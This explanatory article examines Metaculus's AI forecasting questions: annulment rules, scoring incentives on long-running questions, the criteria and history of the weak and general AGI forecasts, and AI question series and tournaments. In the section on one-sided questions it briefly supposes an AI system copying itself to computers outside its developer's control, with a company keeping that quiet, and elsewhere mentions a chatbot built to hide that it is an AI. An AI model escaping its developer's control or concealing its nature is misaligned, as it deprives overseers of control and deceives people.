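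### Ambiguous or annulled

Until April 2023, Metaculus used the resolution "Ambiguous" for every question it couldn't settle. It then introduced "Annulled" for cases where the facts are clear but the question isn't. An "Ambiguous" from 2022 can therefore mean that either the facts or the question was unclear. For example, one question asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, and Metaculus couldn't settle it because researchers define ignition differently depending on their method. Metaculus would annul that question today.

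The labels can still be confusing. Metaculus (2022) asked when the "Metaculus Algorithm" would break its record for worst prediction, with a deadline in 2040. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. If the reason was that it had retired the algorithm, Annulled would have fitted Metaculus's definitions better, since nobody doubted the facts.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. It compares this with the rate for 1,499 questions written by the researchers' own AI system. An expert checked 100 of these and found that three needed annulling, which led to an estimated rate of about 4%, with an uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4%. The AI system may therefore be no better than Metaculus. Its questions also had to resolve within about three months, which left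 much less time for problems to arise than many Metaculus questions have. All three failures involved missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one question, and the permitted sources didn't publish the figures needed for the other two.

### Three AI questions that Metaculus annulled

Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether people could do this through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. It opened on January 10, 2025, and attracted about 1,300 forecasters, who gave it a 75% chance. Metaculus annulled it on January 30. The title leaves room for argument, because if an AI agent opens a delivery website and fills in the form as a person would, the customer could be said to have ordered through either the AI or the website. Annulling the question after 20 days wasted much less of forecasters' time than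 letting them update it for a year would have.

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would deem that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations before 2026. Its 31 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. An October 2023 executive order used the same number as a threshold for reporting models to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, along with its testing and reporting requirements for developers, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts.

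The revocation may explain the annulment, because it removed the most obvious way for the government to reach such a finding. Read strictly, the question resolves No if the government doesn't deem a model to be that large. But many of the forecasters at 90% were probably predicting how large AI models would get, and a No would have lowered their scores because of a change in the law. Annulling the question prevented that, but it also meant that anyone who had said 10% because she expected a new president to cancel the order got no credit.

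The question about AI forecasters had a different weakness, which became clearer as AI improved. "Better than humans" could mean better than most people or better than a team of the best people. By the summer of 2026, the evidence pointed to Yes only under the first meaning, because the best AI agents were outranking most people in a Metaculus tournament but a team of the ten best bots still finished slightly behind ten Pro Forecasters. In 2021, forecasters could easily overlook the difference because no AI program was close to either standard. The community's last estimate was August 2032, and it's hard to know which meaning it refers to.

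### Questions that can only resolve as Yes

Some questions have a clear way to resolve as Yes but not as No. Metaculus gives the example of whether hacking, scams or wrong resolutions would cost the users of any prediction market at least $1 million before 2023. A credible news report of such losses would be enough for a Yes. But the press doesn't cover these markets closely, so a lack of reports proves little, and an administrator would have to do an unreasonable amount of research to establish a No.

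Suppose administrators resolved such a question as Yes when a report appeared and annulled it otherwise. A forecaster who thinks a report has a 30% chance gets no score in the other 70% of cases, so she only needs to care about what happens if the answer is Yes:

| Forecast | Baseline score if Yes | Score if annulled | Average she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −74 | 0 | −22 |
| 99% | +99 | 0 | +30 |

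If a question can resolve Yes but not No, a forecaster does best by claiming near certainty, even if she considers the event unlikely. Metaculus's policy is therefore to annul these questions even if the event clearly happens. That is hard on people who predicted it, but if Metaculus made exceptions, experienced forecasters would learn to raise their forecasts whenever they saw that a question couldn't resolve No.

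A sound question can also become one-sided while it is open. One question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some had entered in February, probably more than 100, but no clear evidence established the number. Administrators couldn't keep the question open to see whether more troops would arrive, because after February it could only become Yes or stay Ambiguous.

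Questions about AI accidents or secret projects could easily turn out the same way. One example is "Will an AI system copy itself to computers outside its developer's control before 2030?" A company might have reasons to keep such an event quiet, so the absence of a report wouldn't show that it hadn't happened. If a disputed report appeared in 2028, administrators would be in the same position as with Kyiv. The author could avoid both problems by asking whether a particular public database will list such an incident, but the question would then partly measure how well the database's staff do their job.

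### Corrections and resolution councils

Metaculus can re-resolve a question if administrators find that the first decision was wrong given the information available at the time. For example, an administrator might mistakenly resolve a question as Yes because a company announced a test score of 91%, overlooking a note that the score came from a different test. The case for re-resolving is weaker if there was no such note but the company withdrew its claim a month later, because the original decision was reasonable when the administrator made it. Question writers can plan for this by stating that the question will resolve on first reports and re-resolve if final results differ, as some election questions do.

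Metaculus can appoint a resolution council, which may be a single person, for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The resolution criteria name the members, who choose the resolution that best fits the question. This makes an ambiguous outcome less likely, because someone has the authority to decide a close case. But forecasters then have to predict the members' judgement as well as the event. Metaculus can replace unavailable members, as it will have to on a question that runs to 2200.

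### When a benchmark changes or disappears

If a question's source disappears or becomes inadequate, administrators look for a functional equivalent and may annul the question if they can't find one. One question relied on an annual Microsoft report for the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022. The report for that year no longer included the figure, and administrators found no substitute.

A source can also keep publishing but change how it calculates its numbers. Metaculus illustrates this with the world's homicide rate for 2021, which one source put at 5.8 per 100,000 people and another at 5.0. A website that switched from one source to the other would show a different rate even though the number of murders was the same. Administrators use the new figures if they consider the change minor. Otherwise, they look for figures produced by the old method, then for another source with similar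 estimates, and annul the question if they find neither.

Correcting a few wrong answers in an AI benchmark would probably count as a minor change, but replacing all the tasks with harder ones, so that the best score falls from 85% to 30%, would not. To resolve the question, administrators would then need new models' results on the old tasks, which researchers have little reason to produce once a harder version exists. Metaculus' *When will an ML model achieve 90% of human-crowd performance on Autocast?* (2022) depends on Autocast, a set of old forecasting questions, and stays open until 2032. If researchers stop using Autocast, an AI system could pass the threshold without anyone publishing the result.

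These failures may also distort the site's record on AI, because the questions that do resolve could make progress look slower than it was. Benchmark designers tend to retire a test when AI systems have nearly solved it, so rapid progress makes annulment more likely. If an AI system scores 97% and the designers then close the test, a question about reaching 99% may never resolve.

### Forecasts that stay for decades

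Automatic withdrawal removes old forecasts from the community prediction, but the default limit is a percentage of the question's lifetime:

| Question's lifetime | Forecast expires after |
|---|---|
| One month | 3 days |
| 2020 to 2080 | 6 years |
| 2020 to 2200 | 18 years |
| April 2021 to the end of 2299 | 28 years |

The limit suits short questions. On the longest ones, a forecast made in 2020 and never updated would still count in 2037, even though AI news arrives just as quickly when a question has a distant deadline.

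It is unclear whether the rule covers forecasts made before automatic withdrawal existed. Metaculus's FAQ makes no exception for them, but its documentation for programmers describes the expiry as an optional end time attached to a forecast when someone submits it. Older forecasts would have no end time unless Metaculus added one. This matters now for a question running from 2020 to 2080, whose first forecasts would expire in 2026, but not until 2038 for one running from 2020 to 2200.

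Recency weighting reduces the influence of old forecasts if new ones keep arriving. An older analysis, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, looked for a lag in the community prediction. If forecasters react slowly to news, a rise today should tend to precede another rise tomorrow. The analysis found a slight tendency of this kind on the largest questions, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. On questions with few forecasts, a move was more likely to reverse, which suggests noise. But this method only works if the prediction moves, so it can't detect the worst case, a question that nobody visits.

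### Thirty minutes of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari 2600 game that AI systems long found hard to learn, because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. It is also one of the tests in Metaculus's question about weak AGI. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), asks when AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes. It opened in January 2021 and closes at the start of 2035, so a forecast lasts about 17 months by default.

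When 58 people had forecast, the Metaculus median was July 27, 2025. With 61 forecasters, it was January 29, 2026 in one version of the page and February 28, 2026 in another. If all 61 forecasts were still standing, the newest nine had about half the weight. A few people can therefore decide the date, and those nine forecasts may be old.

A date forecast that nobody updates becomes wrong even without news. The version with a median of January 29, 2026 had quartiles of March 3, 2025 and May 6, 2027. If everyone left their forecasts unchanged until the median date, and AI still hadn't learned the game that quickly, half of the probability would lie on dates that had passed. Someone who accepts the rest of the curve should discard that half, which moves the median to the old upper quartile, May 6, 2027. The page would still display January 2026, more than 15 months too early by the forecasters'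 own reasoning.

Administrators can neglect questions too. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* analysed the site's early record on AI and reported that the person who wrote many unresolved AI questions intended to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. An update 18 months later says this hadn't happened. Overdue questions can't count for or against the community's record until someone resolves them.

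### How little a long question pays

Forecasters have little to gain from updating very long questions. Suppose a question opens in January 2020, closes at the start of 2200, and resolves in September 2027, and a forecaster averages an excellent +100 while it is open. Because the years after an early resolution count as zero, her final score is

100 × 7.7 / 180 ≈ +4

An update is worth even less. If she spends a weekend in December 2026 reconsidering her forecast, and this raises her score by 50 points for the remaining nine months, she gains 0.2 points in the end. The same improvement throughout a three-month question would earn her 50 points.

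The leaderboards don't make up for this. The 4 points go into her baseline total, where one correct forecast of 80% on a short question can be worth 68. The peer leaderboard divides by coverage, which would presumably shrink along with the score, so her average wouldn't suffer. But the question would count only about a twenty-fifth as much as a normal one. Taken literally, the rule for medal periods also means a question due to close in 2200 can't help anyone win a medal for a period that ends this century, even if it resolves next year.

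Spot scores avoid the shrinking but don't count updates made after the scoring time. For the question that was to run until 2299, Metaculus set that time to April 26, 2021, two days after the question opened.

People may also doubt that they will ever see a score. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a typical user will be alive then, and a 15% chance that this user will still care, which multiply to roughly one in 10,000. The estimate is rough, and an AI question with a distant deadline can resolve much sooner if the event happens, but a forecaster who expects a No has almost no chance of being rewarded in her lifetime.

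People also forecast for reasons other than points. Metaculus's question on the date of AGI has about 1,900 forecasters and 653 comments, although its point rewards are as poor as those of other questions that run as long. Curiosity and public attention seem to keep forecasts on a famous question fairly current, but the Montezuma question attracts neither.

### Shorter questions, groups and reminders

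One remedy is to ask a shorter question about the same subject. Metaculus ran at least two on Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asked for the best result on January 14, 2022, by a system without built-in knowledge of the game. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked the same for February 14, 2023. Both closed two months after opening:

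| Date asked about | Median forecast | Result | Community's baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 80,950 | 43,791 | +168 |
| February 2023 | 1,084,000 | 43,791 | +156 |

Forecasters expected a large improvement by 2023, but the record didn't change. The median forecast was about 25 times too high, yet the community scored close to the maximum of +183. The question's range started at roughly 43,800, apparently the record at the time, and the scoring formula implies that forecasters had put about a tenth of their probability on practically no change, where a flat curve would have put 0.5%. Within two years, people could learn that the typical forecast was too optimistic and that forecasters had taken the possibility of no progress seriously, but not whether AI systems had failed to improve or researchers had lost interest in the game.

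The annulled question on AI forecasters now has several narrower alternatives. One is whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, which 174 forecasters put at 98%. Another, Metaculus (2024), is when an AI will be among the best forecasters on the site, and it closes in 2034 instead of 2299. Only 17 people forecast on it, so splitting a subject into several questions can leave some with very few forecasters.

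A question group can give forecasters regular feedback while still covering distant dates. One group asks whether AI will resolve questions on Metaculus by a series of dates. The part for 2025 has resolved as No, and the others stood at 70% for 2030, 91% for 2035, 90% for 2040 and 96% for 2050. The 2040 forecast should be at least as high as the 2035 one, since anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040. This small error is easy to see because the forecasts are on a single page, and a forecaster can correct it without waiting for another part to resolve.

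Metaculus also tries to make updating forecasts less work. Its *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* explains how forecasters can list their old forecasts, oldest first, and renew each one with a click, though this helps only people who are willing to return.

Key factors are short notes on a question page about things that might change the forecast. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026 and has 820 forecasters. One of its key factors, marked as raising the likelihood, is a June 25 news report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a model. Another, marked as lowering it, is that an executive order had been weakened. Someone who last forecast in January can catch up in a minute, and a visitor can check whether anyone has added recent news. But users have to write the notes, so they tend to appear on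 questions that already get attention, and the Montezuma question had none.

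## The two questions on when general AI will arrive

The most quoted AI forecasts on Metaculus come from two questions. Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) in January 2020, and the page names its author only as Anthony, presumably Aguirre. Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, wrote a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), which opened in August. Both stay open until about the end of 2199. Each question resolves according to its own list of tests, though people often describe either forecast date as the arrival of AGI.

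### The tests for weakly general AI

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has the full criteria as they stood in March 2023. One system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- Reliably pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for passing in text alone.
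- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. These puzzles test common sense through ambiguous words. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the system has to work out that "it" means the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system has to work from pictures of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
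- Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This requirement rules out a bundle of separate systems, such as a chatbot, a maths solver and a game player.

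Metaculus can resolve the question without a formal exam, after a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges accept the claim much later.

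### The tests for general AI

Barnett's question requires abilities that at least some people have. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question, lists four:

- Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which people can exchange text, images and audio. The judges ask difficult questions meant to favour the humans and try to expose the machine.
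- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The developers can give the system a suitable robot body.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each.

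This system must be unified too. One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car. The author and his two experts can also resolve this question without waiting for a demonstration or a company's claim.

The criteria for weakly general AI include playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but the harder list for general AI doesn't. A system could therefore meet the criteria for general AI before any system had met those for weakly general AI, because nobody had tested it on that game.

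### Changes to the wording

The weak question originally asked about the first "artificial general intelligence" system, and the page's web address still contains those words. The newer title fits the tests better, but some people kept using the old name. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a date of 2036 for the first AGI, using the figure from the weak question.

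The general question's criteria have become slightly easier to meet. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average. By February 2026 Metaculus had dropped the 75% condition, according to the saved page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A system that averages 95% but gets 70% in one subject would fail under the older text and pass under the newer one. A good argument for the change is that errors in one subject's answer key could keep even a perfect system below 75%. But people who had already forecast were answering a question with stricter criteria, and Manifold still shows traders the older version even though it promises to follow Metaculus's criteria.

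### Why the weak question is still open

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in late October 2026. Earlier that year Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued that the Atari game was the only requirement of the weak question still unmet. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test requirement, GPT-3 the Winograd requirement and GPT-4 the SAT requirement.

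That count is generous, because Mollick named three different models and the question requires one. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande when OpenAI released it. Newer models are much better at language and mathematics, but even one with a perfect SAT score could fail to qualify, because the question limits the SAT exams allowed in the training data. That limit may be harder for newer models to meet, since companies train them on enormous collections of text and rarely publish what is in them.

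*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because the judges can search for a system's weak points, which doesn't happen in the other three. An ordinary chatbot may also give itself away by refusing to answer a dangerous question or by admitting that it is an AI, so someone would have to build a version that hides what it is. The Loebner contest is no longer much help as a measure, and Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as Ambiguous.

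The remaining task is the game Montezuma's Revenge. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen, struggled with spatial relationships in tests. The post describes the weak question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and says it remains open because of the game and the requirement for one unified system.

Forecasters didn't seem to think AI was many years from learning the game. In November 2025, the Metaculus median was April 29, 2026 for an AI that learns it in under 30 minutes, a far stricter limit than 100 hours. The median for weakly general AI was about a year and a half later. A specialised program can satisfy the 30-minute question, which might explain the gap, but so few people forecast on that question that its median may have been out of date.

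A list like this resolves only when a system passes the last remaining test. Suppose each of the four tests independently has an 80% chance of a recorded pass by the end of 2027. The chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the median date for the whole list is later than 2027 even though AI will probably pass any given test by then. In practice, the same advances help with several tests, which brings the combined date closer to the date for the slowest test.

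### The forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Many of the early figures survive because other publications recorded them. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* compares spring 2023 with earlier years. The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) includes a series of updates from that year, each adding the latest date. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians for October 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy from March 2026. Brackets in the table show the quartiles where available.

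| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong |
| Early 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 21, 2022 | Jan 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| June 19, 2022 | Jan 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
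| December 9, 2022 | Oct 2027 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| About the end of 2024 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
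| February 2026 | | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

The first figure rests on about 20 forecasters. By October 2026 each question had 1,800 or more.

### What moved the dates

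In April 2022 the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about ten years earlier within weeks. Scott Alexander, whom the blog post quotes, linked the change to three announcements: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large Google language model; and Chinchilla, DeepMind's work on how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. He also wondered whether alarm had affected the forecasts, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon.

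Readers of Leong's 2022 post noticed that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, with about 60 arriving in a few days. One reader asked whether earlier forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers had shorter timelines. If nobody else had updated, 60 newcomers would hold about 83% of the total weight under today's recency weights, so they could have moved the date on their own.

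Another reason concerned the requirement for a single system. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one model. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a model that does both, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. This seems a better reason to update than general excitement, because it relates directly to the criteria.

The Decoder says recent progress in language models probably caused the fall up to spring 2023. Its summary says the weak date moved about 25 years in a year, but its own figures, October 2042 and January 2026, are only about 17 years apart.

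On December 9, 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the weak median was October 30, 2027. In late October 2026, after nearly four years of rapid progress, it was September 3, 2027, less than two months earlier. In between, it had been as early as January 2026 and as late as June 2028. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick noted in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The forecasters of 2022 may have been about right, but the same pattern would appear if AI improved faster than they expected while one unfashionable test delayed the result.

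The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026. The timing of a model release wouldn't be enough to show that it caused the change. The key factors listed on the question pages don't help much either. In February 2026, the page for general AI listed a loss of funding for AI companies as making general AI arrive earlier and reliable AI agents as making it arrive later, which looks backwards. One key factor on the weak question's page was a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna, which had 22 votes.

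### Forecasting the forecast

A reader commenting on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) plotted the forecasts for general AI and found that the predicted date had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would match the current date on October 9, 2025. Using only forecasts from 2022 onward, the rate was 16 years per year, and the dates would match on October 31, 2023. Both days passed without general AI by the question's criteria.

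Another reader replied that the conclusion can depend on which line is fitted to the data. The same data also fitted one sharp drop in early 2022 followed by little change. A more basic objection is that a forecaster with good reason to expect that she will lower her date next year should lower it now, so past falls in a well-made forecast shouldn't predict more of them.

Metaculus forecasters have tried to predict such movements themselves. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked where the forecast for AGI would stand on that day. When the question closed in April 2022, about two months before that date, the community median from 81 forecasters was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The answer turned out to be June 2030, five years earlier than the community median, so a change of a year or two in the AGI median shouldn't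 be surprising.

### How people misread the dates

The headline "Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026" presented a 50% chance as a prediction. The article under it also overstated the forecast in two ways. It described the weak system as able to perform all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform, but the criteria require only four such tasks. It also said that the stronger system would have to assemble a car, when a model car is enough.

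*Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* went further and treated the weak AGI date as the date of the apocalypse, partly as a joke. It reported that the date had moved from November to June 2032 in one afternoon. A commenter on Leong's 2023 EA Forum post made the opposite mistake and asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another reader replied that people weren't forecasting weak AGI, only "these specific resolution criteria".

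Neither list includes running a project for months, making a discovery or holding down a job, so a system could pass every test on either list and still be unable to replace most office workers. Conversely, an AI that did most office work but couldn't put a model car together wouldn't count as general AI, however much it changed the economy. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of March 2029, about four years earlier than the general AI question's median that October. Different people forecast on the two questions, but the gap suggests that forecasters expected something other than conversation, most likely the robotics task, to delay general AI.

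In October 2026 the median dates for weak AGI and general AI were 38 months apart, yet forecasters expected superintelligence only 28 months after weak AGI. Taken at face value, these forecasts put superintelligence before general AI. The robot requirement in the general AI question might explain this, since a superintelligent program could arrive before a robot dexterous enough to meet the requirement. It is at least as likely that forecasters didn't compare the questions.

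The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows how much the definition matters. The institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, when one system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. Their median answer was 2060. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or would change the world as profoundly. They evidently thought passing a list of tests would be much easier than achieving the transformation most people have in mind when they hear "AGI".

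The latest weak forecast had a lower quartile of September 23, 2026, so by late October more than a quarter of its probability was on dates that had already passed. If forecasters simply hadn't updated, we can discard that part, as with the Montezuma question, and the median moves from September 2027 to the second half of 2028. But some forecasters may have left it there deliberately, because the question resolves to the date when the system was first described. Anyone who thinks an existing AI qualifies should therefore put some probability on past dates.

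### Are they worth quoting?

These forecasts are valuable largely because of their history. Anyone can read the criteria, see how wide the distribution is and compare today's figure with the one from 2021. A survey of researchers may come out only every few years, and a company executive who says "AGI by 2028" may never define the term. Epoch AI included the Metaculus dates in a review of AI timelines. Among forecasts based on judgement, it gave them a weight of 0.23, less than Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, but more than the research group AI Impacts.

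One participant in the EA Forum discussion thought the forecast dates were no more useful than flipping a coin to decide between two periods. The site's record on yes-or-no AI questions partly supports him. On 13 such questions, the community prediction a year before resolution had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than always predicting 50%. That is too few questions to settle the matter, and none of them was about AGI. Another participant defended the dates as rough averages of what informed people think, most useful for seeing how opinion changes. This defence is reasonable, but it justifies reporting the direction of change more than the exact month.

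The crowd is a more serious worry, since its members choose to take part and earn almost no extra points for a careful answer. In October 2022, the superforecasters' date for general AI was 2060 and the Metaculus median was 2040, even though Hadshar considers the Metaculus criteria harder. The choice of forecasters alone therefore made a difference of at least 20 years. The volunteers weren't necessarily wrong. The superforecasters' 90% interval began in 2035, so they gave about a 5% chance to any earlier date, which looks far too low given the progress since then. People who are unusually interested in AI may expect too much of it, but they may also have noticed its progress sooner.

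Forecasts of general AI still disagree. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median of 2050 from an expert panel, two decades after the Metaculus date. The panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists, so the experts were predicting each other's opinions as well as the technology.

Critics who call the tests outdated are mostly right, but replacing one, such as the Atari game, with a newer challenge would break the comparison with 2020, which is one of the main reasons to look at the question. A writer can avoid much of the problem by describing the tests when citing the forecast. For example, a writer could say that in October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that by November 2030 someone would announce a single AI that can pass for a person through two hours of hard questioning, build a model Ferrari, and do very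 well on a set of exams and programming problems.

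## AI question series, tournaments and the partners who pay for them

Metaculus groups many of its AI questions into sets, often because a partner wants to know something specific. In July 2026, Metaculus listed 41 question series. Thirteen were mainly about AI and together held about 400 questions. The largest were AI Demonstrations (71 questions), Business of AI (63) and AI Technical Benchmarks (62).

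### Series, tournaments and indexes

A question series collects questions on one theme. Its leaderboard is only for interest, with no prize money or medals. A tournament offers both and often has a partner, such as a charity or a government agency, that hopes to use the forecasts. Metaculus doesn't apply the labels strictly. In October 2024, its *Tournaments* page included 27 questions on Chinese AI chips, though they had no prize.

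In early 2025, Metaculus added indexes for subjects too broad for a single question (Metaculus, 2025). The first was about how ready the world is for AGI. An index combines the forecasts on several narrower questions, each with a weight and a direction. For example, the readiness index might rise when a good safety law becomes more likely and fall when a serious accident does. Nobody can score the weights, because readiness has no true value to compare them with.

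### From a partner's problem to a report

Metaculus asks a client what it needs to know, turns that into questions, and has people forecast and explain their reasoning. Its 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute, called AI Pathways, followed this pattern. According to Metaculus, the organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and whether laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts named developments that could push the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked these developments, looked for US policies and agreements between laboratories that might affect the top twenty or so, and wrote questions about them.

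About 20 people took part over two days, in teams that mixed AI experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster. One forecast put the chance of more than ten organisations being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered the average question, so one participant with unusual views could change the median a lot. Metaculus described the numbers as having "low to moderate resilience".

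Pro Forecasters suit clients who want written reasons or need forecasts updated on a schedule. Metaculus picks them from its top scorers and requires at least 75 resolved questions, normally over a year or more, and a history of clear comments. Most have answered hundreds or thousands of questions. An open tournament gives the client less control over who answers, but it can bring in someone nobody would have thought to hire.

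Pros who forecast AI may also work in the field. For example, Metaculus features Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a think tank on AI policy. That background probably makes him better informed, but it doesn't address the worry that people who forecast AI share the same assumptions.

The finished product is often a report. Metaculus advertises an eight-page report on US research budgets, which Coefficient Giving commissioned, and a 65-page report for the website Our World in Data. In the second, Pros forecast 30 measures of human progress up to a century ahead. They expected high growth and much higher productivity, largely because of AI, and treated an AI disaster as a small but real risk to the world's population.

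### The main AI projects

| Project | Began | Partner or source of the questions | Prizes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI Progress | December 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | 111 |
| AI Pathways workshop | 2023 | Future of Life Institute | None | Based on about 20 developments |
| Future of AI | January 2024 | Arb Research | None | 20 |
| Five Years After AGI | By October 2024 | Metaculus | None | 31 |
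| AI 2027 | June 2025 | Authors of the scenario advised | None | 16 |
| Labor Automation Tournament | 2026 | Renaissance Philanthropy, Schultz Family Foundation | $35,000 | 93 |

(The question counts for the three series are from July 2026.)

Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) grew out of *Long list of AI questions*, which the consultancy Arb Research compiled for Open Philanthropy. Arb tried to separate questions that suited a tournament from those nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, and admitted that the boundary was fairly arbitrary. It thought fewer questions would suit Metaculus than Manifold, because Metaculus requires explicit and rigorous criteria. The Metaculus series covers subjects such as new AI models, laboratories' safety teams and the EU's AI law.

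Other projects started from scenarios. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a future in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and an arms race between the US and China follows. In *Forecast AI 2027*, Christian Williams (2025) announced a question series on the scenario's main milestones, so people can doubt one part of the story, such as the government's reaction, without rejecting the rest. The Foresight Institute took a more hopeful approach. In one of its two scenarios, AI tools are powerful but controllable and have little independence. The accompanying Metaculus tournament offered a prize for comments.

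Five Years After AGI asks what the world will be like by then. In October 2026, Metaculus gave these forecasts:

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the US population in work | 39.7% (17.7–55.6%) | 28 |
| World economic growth per year | 7.4% (3.4–11.6%) | 35 |
| People living in extreme poverty | 6.5% (3.2–8.3%) | 35 |
| Chance that someone has uploaded a human mind | 4.5% | 85 |

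Brackets show the quartiles. If AGI arrives in late 2030, nobody can score these forecasts until late 2035. The small numbers of forecasters are also a reason to be careful.

### Forecasting AI Progress

Open Philanthropy commissioned its first AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and the large public tournament opened in December 2020. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes the aim as collecting a "massive dataset" of AI forecasts over many periods, which Metaculus would use to improve its methods and map the future of AI. The advisory board included Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, both then at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind, another forecasting company, which ran the questions in parallel.

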